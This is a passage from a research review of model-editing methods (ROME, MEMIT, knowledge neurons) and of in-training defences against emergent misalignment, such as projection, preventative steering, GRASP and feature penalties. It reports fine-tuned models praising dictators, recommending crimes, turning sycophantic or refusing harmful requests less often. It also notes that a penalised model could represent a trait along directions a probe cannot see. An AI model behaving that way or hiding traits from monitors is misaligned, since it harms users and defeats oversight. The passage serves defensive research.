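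Meng and colleagues also restored activations while holding the MLP contributions at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, so their effect must have depended on the MLPs above them. They concluded that the middle MLPs look up properties of the subject when the model processes the end of its name, and that attention in higher layers carries the result to the end of the sentence. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

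### Writing a new fact into one layer

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) tests this account by writing a new fact, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris, into one middle-layer MLP. It treats the MLP's second weight matrix as a key-value memory, as Bau and colleagues had done with image generators.

The key is the vector that enters this matrix at the last token of "Space Needle". Because the words before the name also affect the key, ROME averages it over 50 short random texts placed before the name. Gradient descent then finds the value, a vector that would make the model continue with "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. Without such a constraint, changing one property can disturb others. Hase and colleagues mention an edit to an island's location that made the model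 treat the island as a university campus.

ROME then changes the weights using the rank-one update, with the matrix $C$ of existing keys estimated from Wikipedia text. A later method from the same group, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

### Knowledge neurons

A year before ROME, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, had located facts with gradients instead. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". For each neuron inside an MLP, they scaled the activation up from zero to its actual value $\bar w$ and added up the gradient of the right answer's probability $P$ along the way:

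$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha .$$

A neuron gets a high score if turning it up makes "Dublin" much more likely. Some high-scoring neurons may respond to the wording instead of the fact, so Dai and colleagues kept only those that scored highly for most of several differently worded prompts. This left about four neurons per fact. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. Changing neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect.

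To change a fact, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from the output weights of these neurons and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases. The same operation on randomly chosen neurons never succeeded, so the localisation selected better neurons than chance did, but changing a different part of the model might have worked better.

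Most knowledge neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas causal tracing pointed to GPT's middle layers. The results are more similar at the position where each model produces its answer. Dai and colleagues examined only that position, which in BERT is the blank, and Meng and colleagues also found strong effects there in GPT's top layers. The two methods may have identified different stages of recall, although the models also differ.

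### The original scores

Meng and colleagues tested their edits on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements written for this purpose. An edit succeeds if the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score applies the same criterion to rewordings of the prompt. Specificity is how often the true answer remains more probable than the inserted one for similar subjects, whose facts should not change. The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL.

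| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| MEND, a second network that predicts the weight change | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME scored well in all three columns. Fine-tuning without a limit also changed the answers for similar subjects, and with a limit it often failed on reworded prompts. Editing knowledge neurons achieved little more than leaving the model alone, though the method was designed for BERT and single-word answers. These scores were a large advance in 2022, but the criterion is lenient, because a model passes if it ranks "Paris" above "Seattle", even if it would answer with something else.

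Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different tokens and layers and found that it worked best at the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Causal tracing had identified the same location, and they took this agreement as confirmation that the model stores facts there. But both results are averages over many facts, and they could agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show where to edit it.

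### Does a fact's trace predict where to edit it?

Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME and MEMIT usually edit this model somewhere between layers 4 and 9, but for many facts the traces peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The usual edits worked on these facts too.

For each fact, they applied ROME separately at several layers spread through the network. They measured success by how much of the possible gain in probability the edit achieved:

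$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.99, for example, gives a score of 0.99. They also computed the fact's tracing effect at each layer, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative ($-0.13$), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

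They then fitted three linear regressions to predict the rewrite score. The first used only the layer's number, treated as a category so that each layer could have its own average. The second used only the tracing effect, and the third used both and let the influence of tracing differ between layers. The layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the rewrite score ($R^2$) and tracing alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer explained.

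This comparison is less informative than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also holds for measures that leave more variation to explain. On reworded prompts, the layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3 per cent. Hase and colleagues found much the same with GPT-2 XL, with another dataset, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them. The result was also similar when they restricted the analysis to the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

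All these tests use short statements that link a subject to an object. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most research on model editing does the same, because such facts are the easiest to edit and score. For other kinds of knowledge, tracing might be more useful or even less useful.

### Five versions of the editing problem

Tracing may have failed because inserting a false fact is a different task from recovering a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four more versions of the problem, some closer to what tracing measures. In their example, the model knows that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. They tested each version with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one or five layers. The table shows how much of the variation in the rewrite score the choice of edited layer explained for these methods, and the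 most that tracing added to that for any of them.

| Version | Goal of the edit | Explained by layer (%) | Largest addition from tracing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely | 68–95 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the answer from the corrupted run likely | 7–75 | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 64–93 | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" even more likely | 38–91 | 1.1 |
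| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely when the subject is noisy | 35–70 | 3.2 |

Causal tracing added almost nothing to predictions of how well an edit would erase a fact, even though the fact's location would seem to matter most there. Fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and also aims to recover the true answer, was a partial exception. Tracing improved predictions of its success by 2.7 points when fine-tuning one layer and 3.2 points when fine-tuning five, but by less than 1 point with ROME and MEMIT. Hase and colleagues attribute the exception to the noisy input, because neither the choice of answer nor the direction of the change made much difference in the other versions of the task. Even in fact forcing, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace, and the task has little practical use because it trains the model to recall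 a fact when the subject's name is obscured by noise.

### Why another layer can override a fact

The best place to change a fact can differ from the place that carries it. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the model's central highway for information. Suppose the model answers "Seattle" if the total of a certain quantity is positive and "Paris" if it is negative, and that layer 17 contributes 4 while layer 6 contributes 0. Tracing would attribute the answer entirely to layer 17. But an edit that makes layer 6 contribute −6 for this subject brings the total to −2, so the model answers "Paris" even though layer 17 still carries the old fact.

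Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, in which many layers could store a given fact, some happen to do so, and an edit to one layer can override what others have accumulated. This fits the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that the middle layers are interchangeable. Hase and colleagues have reservations about that conjecture, however, because arbitrarily swapping layers badly damages a transformer. They leave the mechanism to future work.

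Tracing has still helped find the right kind of component. It pointed to the MLPs and the last token of the subject, and ROME does work better on average at that token than at others. Tracing is weaker at choosing a layer for a particular fact, and *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives another reason for this. It traced the location of the Eiffel Tower to layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on how the prompt was worded. These are single examples, but such variation is a problem for a method that edits only one layer.

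How well the average trace predicts edit success also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words in any order. Across layers, the correlation between tracing and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers with weak traces. Gradients and switching off MLPs gave nearly the same locations as tracing in both models, so the low correlation in Dream doesn't seem to come from a fault in one localisation method.

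*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) chooses layers from the gradients for the old and new answers, while *Moir* (2026) still selects them by averaged causal tracing. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers of Gemma 3, a model that handles text and images. Edits succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time with tracing and 94.8 per cent without it. Tracing raised a finer-grained generalisation score from 70.9 to 75.0, but lowered the matching score for leaving other knowledge unchanged from 19.8 to 17.4. Tracing therefore beat one arbitrary choice of layers on some measures, but this comparison doesn't show that it finds the best layer for each fact.

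### Locating the mechanism instead of the output

Causal tracing measures only how an activation affects the final answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that this favours the components that extract a fact and put it into words, but that edits should target the components that look it up. If an edit leaves the lookup intact, a different kind of question may still retrieve the old fact.

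They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probing, so they first identified the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLPs that influence it through those components.

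The edit was ordinary fine-tuning restricted to the chosen components. It trained the model to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes while keeping its other knowledge. Guo and colleagues compared the lookup layers with components chosen by causal tracing, with random components containing the same number of weights, and with fine-tuning of the whole model. The random components are a valuable control because training fewer weights could by itself make an edit more robust.

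Editing the lookup layers was the only method whose changes carried over well to multiple-choice questions. There it gave the new sport more often than any other method, by over 40 points. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the correct sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. This recovered up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. (Guessing among three sports would get a third right.)

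Probes gave similar results. They could still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing, but much less accurately after edits to the lookup layers. This evidence is weaker than the rest because Guo and colleagues used the same kind of probe to choose those layers. Multiple-choice questions and retraining are more independent tests.

The advantage did not hold in every task. Most methods performed about equally well at changing the sport of every player of one sport to golf. The relearning result comes only from the task with selected athletes, because the models relearned the sports too easily in the golf task and relearned almost nothing on CounterFact, whichever components had been edited. Editing the lookup layers still gave the most robust answers to multiple-choice questions on CounterFact.

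These findings conflict less with those of Hase and colleagues than the opposing conclusions suggest. Both groups found that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and in Guo and colleagues' experiments, edits guided by it often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Hase and colleagues showed that tracing a single fact doesn't help to choose which layer to edit, but they also found that the choice of layer matters a great deal. Guo and colleagues used a different method to choose one set of components for a whole group of facts, and tested whether the edits still held for new kinds of question. Their results are good evidence that understanding a mechanism can help in choosing where to edit, at least for some tasks.

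### Testing edits as people would use them

Most studies of fact editing have used tests that make it easier for the model to give the right answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied editing methods to questions that models had got wrong, taken from three standard collections. With one edit at a time, Llama-2-7b-chat gave the right answer 38.5 per cent of the time on average across six methods, compared with about 96 per cent in the usual tests.

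One cause is teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the test feeds the whole correct answer to the model and checks its prediction for each token separately. If the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", a model that would have begun with "Albert" still receives "Wilhelm" before it predicts the next word. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it ignores anything the model would have added.

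Yang, Sun and colleagues changed these conditions in experiments on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above. The figures are percentages. WISE is a method that stores edits in a separate memory.

| Test condition | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 90.8 |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 83.8 |
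| The model continues from its own words | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 10.8 |

The largest drop comes from letting the model's output run until it ends on its own. Some edited models kept repeating the right name, and others went on to contradict themselves, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The last row is somewhat harsh, since a reader might forgive the repetition. But even before this change, scores were well below those on the usual test.

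Under these conditions, ROME no longer has a clear lead over fine-tuning. Over the full set of questions, ROME scored between 56 and 69 per cent on the three models, and fine-tuning scored between 56 and 61 per cent. ROME was clearly better on Llama-3-8B and about equal or slightly worse on the other two.

### Many edits and their consequences

Maintaining a model would require correcting more than one fact, so Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, each to the model that the previous edit had produced. After editing with ROME or MEMIT, all three models gave the new answers at most 0.2 per cent of the time, and their accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 3 per cent or less. Fine-tuning kept between 23 and 53 per cent of the new answers but also severely damaged the models' other knowledge. GRACE, which stores edits outside the original weights, preserved all the unrelated answers,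 but the edited models gave the new ones only about 2 per cent of the time.

To see how this failure develops, the researchers gave MEMIT 100 edits in five batches of 20 and retested every batch after each round. Later edits erased earlier ones, and each new batch was less successful than the last. MEMIT did better when it inserted all 1,000 facts in a single batch, but no method they tried with batches reached 30 per cent.

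Newer methods last longer, though the published tests are often much shorter. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces RoSE and tests it on up to 40 successive edits. On Qwen2.5-7B, RoSE still scored 64.9 per cent overall after 40 edits, the best of the methods compared. On Llama-3.1-8B, it led with 67.3 per cent after 20 edits but fell to 59.2 per cent after 40. These scores measure something different from the 1,000-edit test, so they can't show how much of the problem RoSE has solved.

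A useful edit should also change the model's answers to questions that follow from the new fact. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should say that a visitor there needs euros. Yang, Sun and colleagues left out such questions because answering them takes reasoning as well as knowledge, so the low scores they reported cover only direct questions and rewordings. Meng and colleagues had already found in 2022 that editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change the reverse statement, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", which needs a separate edit.

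Meng and colleagues' examples of longer text are more encouraging, but they show a risk. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had clearly affected more than the sentence used to make it. But those details were not part of the edit, and Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will fill in plausible new facts that are probably false.

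## Steering and removing internal features during fine-tuning

Unlike someone editing a fact, who already knows which statement is wrong, a person repairing a classifier may not know what it relies on. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) addressed this by splitting a classifier's activations into features that a person could interpret, judging which ones were irrelevant to the task, and switching those off. Two methods from 2025 use related operations to prevent a language model from learning an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further on a narrower dataset.

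### Switching off features in a profession classifier

The features came from sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks which, as Zhang and colleagues explain, researchers train on the activations of a frozen language model. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, and $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly that feature is present. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total size of the $f_i$, so most of them are zero for any given text. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, so concepts that share neurons can have separate features. The error $\varepsilon(x)$, which nobody can inspect, still accounted for 1 to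 15 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using a linear classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

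Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if they set each feature to zero, and kept the 67 features with large effects. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most and checked which words became more or less likely without it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including one that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and set these to zero for every text. In an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased data with these features still set to zero.

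The table gives percentages on the balanced test set. The gender column scores the same predictions as if they were guesses at the person's gender, so 50 means they match gender no more often than chance. The last column is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Probe restricted to concept scores | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
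| 55 features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then trained further | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels removed | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing the features almost eliminated the classifier's reliance on gender and required no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors. After further training, the classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data. Features also worked much better than neurons. Marks and colleagues gave up on judging neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

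They conclude that their judgements were highly informative, because removing the features they picked worked as well as removing the 55 that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two sets of 55 features chosen from the 67 share at least 43, so the judgement mostly consisted of deciding which 12 to keep. Removing 55 of the 67 at random would have been a more direct control, but they did not include it as a baseline.

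The optional last step, further training, did not bring back the reliance on gender, even though gender still predicted the label perfectly in the data. This was presumably because the features that carried gender information stayed at zero.

### A shortcut in fine-tuning data

Most tests of the newer methods concern emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

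*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan et al., 2026) treats this as shortcut learning. Every training example contains flawed code and also reads like the work of a malicious author. Because the two always occur together, the model learns both, and the malicious persona then affects its answers on every topic.

Measured rates of misalignment depend heavily on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions but 6 per cent on a set of 48. Percentages from different studies are therefore not comparable, and a method is best judged against its own controls.

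### Two operations on an activation

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Marks, proposed concept ablation fine-tuning. On every pass during fine-tuning, the software removes the part of an activation $h$ that lies along an unwanted direction $v$ of length 1:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v .$$

Suppose $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$. The component of $h$ along $v$ is $h \cdot v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and subtracting $2v$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The activation $(5, 5)$ has a component of 7 along $v$, and subtracting $7v$ also leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The two activations differed only along $v$, so later layers now receive the same input for both. The projection also removes the part of the gradient along $v$ during backpropagation, so the gradient does not push earlier layers to change that component.

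Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), adds the unwanted direction instead. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how to find the direction for "evil". A model answers the same questions twice, once with instructions to be evil and once with instructions to be helpful. Another model checks that the answers fit the instructions. The persona vector $e$ is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. During fine-tuning, the software computes

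$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\, e,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and it stops adding the vector once training is over.

Steering a model toward evil during fine-tuning can keep it from becoming evil once the steering stops, because the steering replaces a change training would otherwise make to the weights. Suppose the component along $v$ starts at 2, but the model would fit the training texts best if it were 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to add the missing 3. If the software adds $3v$ instead, the component is already 5, so the weights don't need to change to raise it. The table extends this example to other interventions and shows the component after each one stops.

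| During fine-tuning | Change learned by the weights | Component afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +3 | 5 |
| $3v$ added | 0 | 2 |
| $3v$ subtracted | +6 | 8 |
| Component projected out | none, since it has no effect on the loss | 2 |

Subtracting $3v$ from the activations of the model in the first row after training steers the component back to 2, but the weights still produce 5 whenever the subtraction stops.

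### Tests of projection

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested projection on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions, Nadaf ran the model, before any harmful fine-tuning, on identical answers after two different prompts. One prompt described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and the other described the same speaker as careful. Nadaf then took the main directions in which the model's activations differed between the two.

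Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice produced misaligned answers 27.7 per cent of the time. Projecting out the persona directions throughout training reduced the rate to 0.0 per cent and made the answers more coherent. Projecting out the same number of random directions gave a rate of 27.5 per cent. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the choice of directions mattered. The persona directions may carry more of the activation than random ones do, and Nadaf did not control for this.

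Projecting out the same directions after fine-tuning was less effective. It removed only 36 per cent of the misalignment, while projecting out random directions removed none. The experiment does not show whether this is because the trained model also expresses the trait in other ways or because projection is a weaker operation after training.

The projection also kept the model from learning what the data taught. The share of answers that followed the training data within its own subject fell from 90 per cent to zero. Nadaf points out that this measure uses the same alignment scores as the main result, so some fall was inevitable. Being a reckless adviser on one subject may also be part of the persona that the projection removes. If so, the method avoided the side effect by blocking the behaviour that the data was meant to teach.

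Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object to projection on related grounds. A model may have good uses for a concept, so a repair should remove the new link between the concept and the task and leave the concept alone. Their method, GRASP, acts on the weights. It first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way and finds the strongest pattern in each layer's weight change, a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ like those used to edit facts. It then discards this model and trains again from the start, removing the same pattern from every gradient $g$:

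$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top .$$

The weights keep their existing component along that pattern, but fine-tuning cannot add to it. Users don't have to name the unwanted trait, because the method relies on the assumption that a surprising trait shared by every example dominates the weight change. If the task dominated instead, GRASP would block part of the intended learning, so Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the pattern before using it.

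GRASP reportedly removed all misalignment from a model with 32 billion weights trained on insecure code, while preserving 98 per cent of the ordinary fine-tuned model's performance on the task. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. Fine-tuning another model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit posts moved its answers on unrelated political topics to the right. GRASP more than halved this shift and improved the financial advice.

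Nadaf also tried removing the persona directions from weight gradients, which made almost no difference (26.6 per cent misaligned, against 26.7 without it). This result and GRASP's can both be right, because GRASP takes its patterns from the weight changes themselves, while Nadaf took the directions from activations. Nadaf found that these directions, when carried over to the weights, hardly overlap with the weight changes responsible for misalignment.

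A direction found in one fine-tuning experiment may also fail on a model trained with different data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) removed misalignment directions from the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction reduced misalignment, but removing one taken from a copy of the same model trained on insecure code increased it.

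### Tests of preventative steering

Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with other defences on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, covering code, law, medicine and security. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate given answers, steering was excellent at preventing misalignment and the answers stayed coherent. But the model learned the narrow task less well, and in reinforcement learning, steering could prevent learning altogether. A likely reason is that a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, so a vector that makes it more evil also makes those answers worse to learn from.

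The best defence overall in their comparison changed the training data, not the activations. It mixed in ordinary question-and-answer examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned much lower probability to them than the aligned model did. Choosing the examples at random worked less well and made answers less coherent.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering changes anything besides its target in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making things up), and varied the steering strength from 0 to 3. Without steering, this training raised the measured trait from 4–34 per cent to 89–100 per cent. The table shows the trait at full steering strength, along with the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

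| Model | Trait in the data | Trait at full strength (%) | Harmful requests that succeed, without and with steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8 | 20 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3 | 72.3 → 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6 | 61.0 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4 | 48 → 48 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0 | 91.2 → 6.3 |

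The models kept their general ability. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, varied by at most 2.1 points within each series of strengths, and coherence did not fall. The suppression was disappointing, however, since only one of the six models ended with the trait below 50 per cent.

The hallucination vector had a far larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. That happened to improve safety here, but Tang and colleagues suspect that much of the change only undid damage from the hallucination data, which seems to have weakened refusals by itself. Steering the larger Qwen model against sycophancy left its HarmBench result unchanged but raised its compliance with unsafe requests on another safety test, XSTest, from 42 to 59 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, and the study had no random vector as a control, so it cannot show that these side effects depend on the particular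 direction.

For comparison, Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors from the original models while the models were answering. This kept both traits below 6 per cent, but made the answers much less coherent in one of the six cases. These models had never trained on the trait data, so the result doesn't show that steering after training is better. Nadaf's before-and-after comparison is fairer because it applies the same projection to the same kind of fine-tuned model. Its results favour intervening during training.

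The direction of steering matters, as the toy case suggests. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, steered a model away from the misaligned persona while it trained on bad medical advice, and this increased misalignment. According to Nadaf, the rate rose from 24 to 51 per cent, whereas a random vector of the same size lowered it. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to training compensating for the subtraction, although each condition had only one run. They also found that the usual low-rank fine-tuning moved a larger model towards the persona direction, while fine-tuning all its weights on the same insecure code moved it away and did not cause broad misalignment. A direction that predicts misalignment under one training method may therefore not predict it under another.

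### Putting the feature in the loss instead

Projection and preventative steering change the activations but not the loss function. A developer could instead measure the trait with a probe and add its score $s(h)$ to the loss as an auxiliary objective. Training would then favor any change that lowers the score. If $s(h) = h \cdot v$, the model can lower it by losing the trait or by representing the trait along a direction that the probe doesn't measure. The second change would make the probe unreliable. Using a fixed vector in the forward pass doesn't create this pressure, because lowering $h \cdot v$ doesn't in itself reduce the loss. The model may still come to represent the trait in another direction, but only if doing so helps it fit the training data.

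Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, put sparse autoencoder features in the loss and found both the benefit and the danger. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and looked for features that changed when fine-tuning made the model misaligned. They kept the 20 that most reliably caused misalignment when added to the original model and reduced it when subtracted from the misaligned one. For a feature that grows with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

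$$\max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's activation in the model under training and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original. Features that shrink with misalignment get the opposite penalty. The model can therefore use these features as much as it did before, but pays for any further movement towards misalignment.

After the model was fine-tuned on bad financial advice, 40 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A moderate penalty on selected internal features reduced this to 21 per cent. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were then incoherent. Penalising the features found with financial data also reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on other subjects. At one setting, misalignment fell by an average of 93 per cent across six datasets, while success at the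 narrow task fell by about 4 per cent in relative terms. Penalising random features, or those that had changed most, had a partial effect at best.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their penalty with preventative steering and with steering after training. The penalty gave the best balance between preventing misalignment and preserving the task, though they were testing their own method. With the penalty, the model could still learn to give bad financial advice, whereas in Nadaf's experiment the narrow task disappeared along with the misalignment. The loss of the task may therefore come from removing whole directions rather than being an unavoidable result of preventing misalignment.

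These results come from one pass through the training data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the layers after the penalised one, so it did not depend on changes in those layers. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's while the fine-tuned model wrote its answer made the misalignment disappear, so the cause must lie in that layer or before it. A new search found other features in the same layer that could control misalignment, and adding them to the penalty kept the rate lower. This suggests that misalignment had returned through features other than the original 20. Projection could fail in the same way, since it also covers only the chosen directions.

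### Finding unwanted lessons in the data

A developer could avoid some of this struggle by finding out what a model would learn from a dataset before training on it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) did this for Dolci, a public preference dataset. Each example pairs a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

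They ran both responses through a sparse autoencoder and grouped features that tend to occur together. For each group, they measured how much more often its features appeared in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Suppose web links appear in 60 per cent of the chosen responses about sensitive topics and 20 per cent of the rejected ones, a difference of 40 points, while the difference on all other topics is 5 points. Subtracting 5 from 40 leaves 35 points, which suggests that the data teach the model to add links specifically on sensitive topics. The subtraction matters because chosen responses may be longer on every topic and so activate more features of every kind.

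Across groups of features, the change predicted from these measurements explained 90 per cent of the variation in how much Llama-3.1-8B's own responses changed with training ($R^2 = 0.9$). Predictions of effects tied to particular kinds of prompt were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$). The analysis also showed that some examples in Dolci reward answering unsafe requests, and models trained on the data became easier to misuse.

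Once a developer finds that training data teaches an unwanted trait, a probe can select the examples or individual words to leave out of training. Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in the data, including a habit of mentioning goblins, and compared this filtering with preventative steering, with prompts that ask for the unwanted trait during training, and with subtracting a probe's score from the reward. Filtering out individual words was less reliable for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness, which aren't tied to particular words, while the other methods worked more consistently.

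In a test on excessive formatting, removing words and adjusting the reward worked best, usually with little loss of general ability. But most methods were imprecise. For example, using a linear probe meant to detect bold text also reduced emojis and tables, because the probe had effectively learned to detect decorated text in general. Using sparse autoencoder features affected other kinds of formatting less, but removed less of the targeted formatting.

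Preventative steering did poorly when the goal was to strengthen refusals of harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues steered against refusal while the model trained on chosen responses, so that the weights would have to compensate by refusing more. But some of those responses comply with harmful requests, so training on them also encouraged compliance. The refusal direction then had less influence on the trained model, which suggests that training had bypassed the intervention. Steering towards refusal on the rejected responses worked better, because the added vector already accounted for the refusals that the model was being trained to avoid. However, across models with 7 to 70 billion weights, only adjusting the reward fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones.

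The hardest learned behaviors to remove were those tied to particular prompts. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four, including flattery in answers about physics and invented links on sensitive topics. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering the preference data was unlikely to prevent objectionable fan fiction, because the data from an earlier stage of training contained a much larger set of similar examples.

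## Using probe scores as rewards

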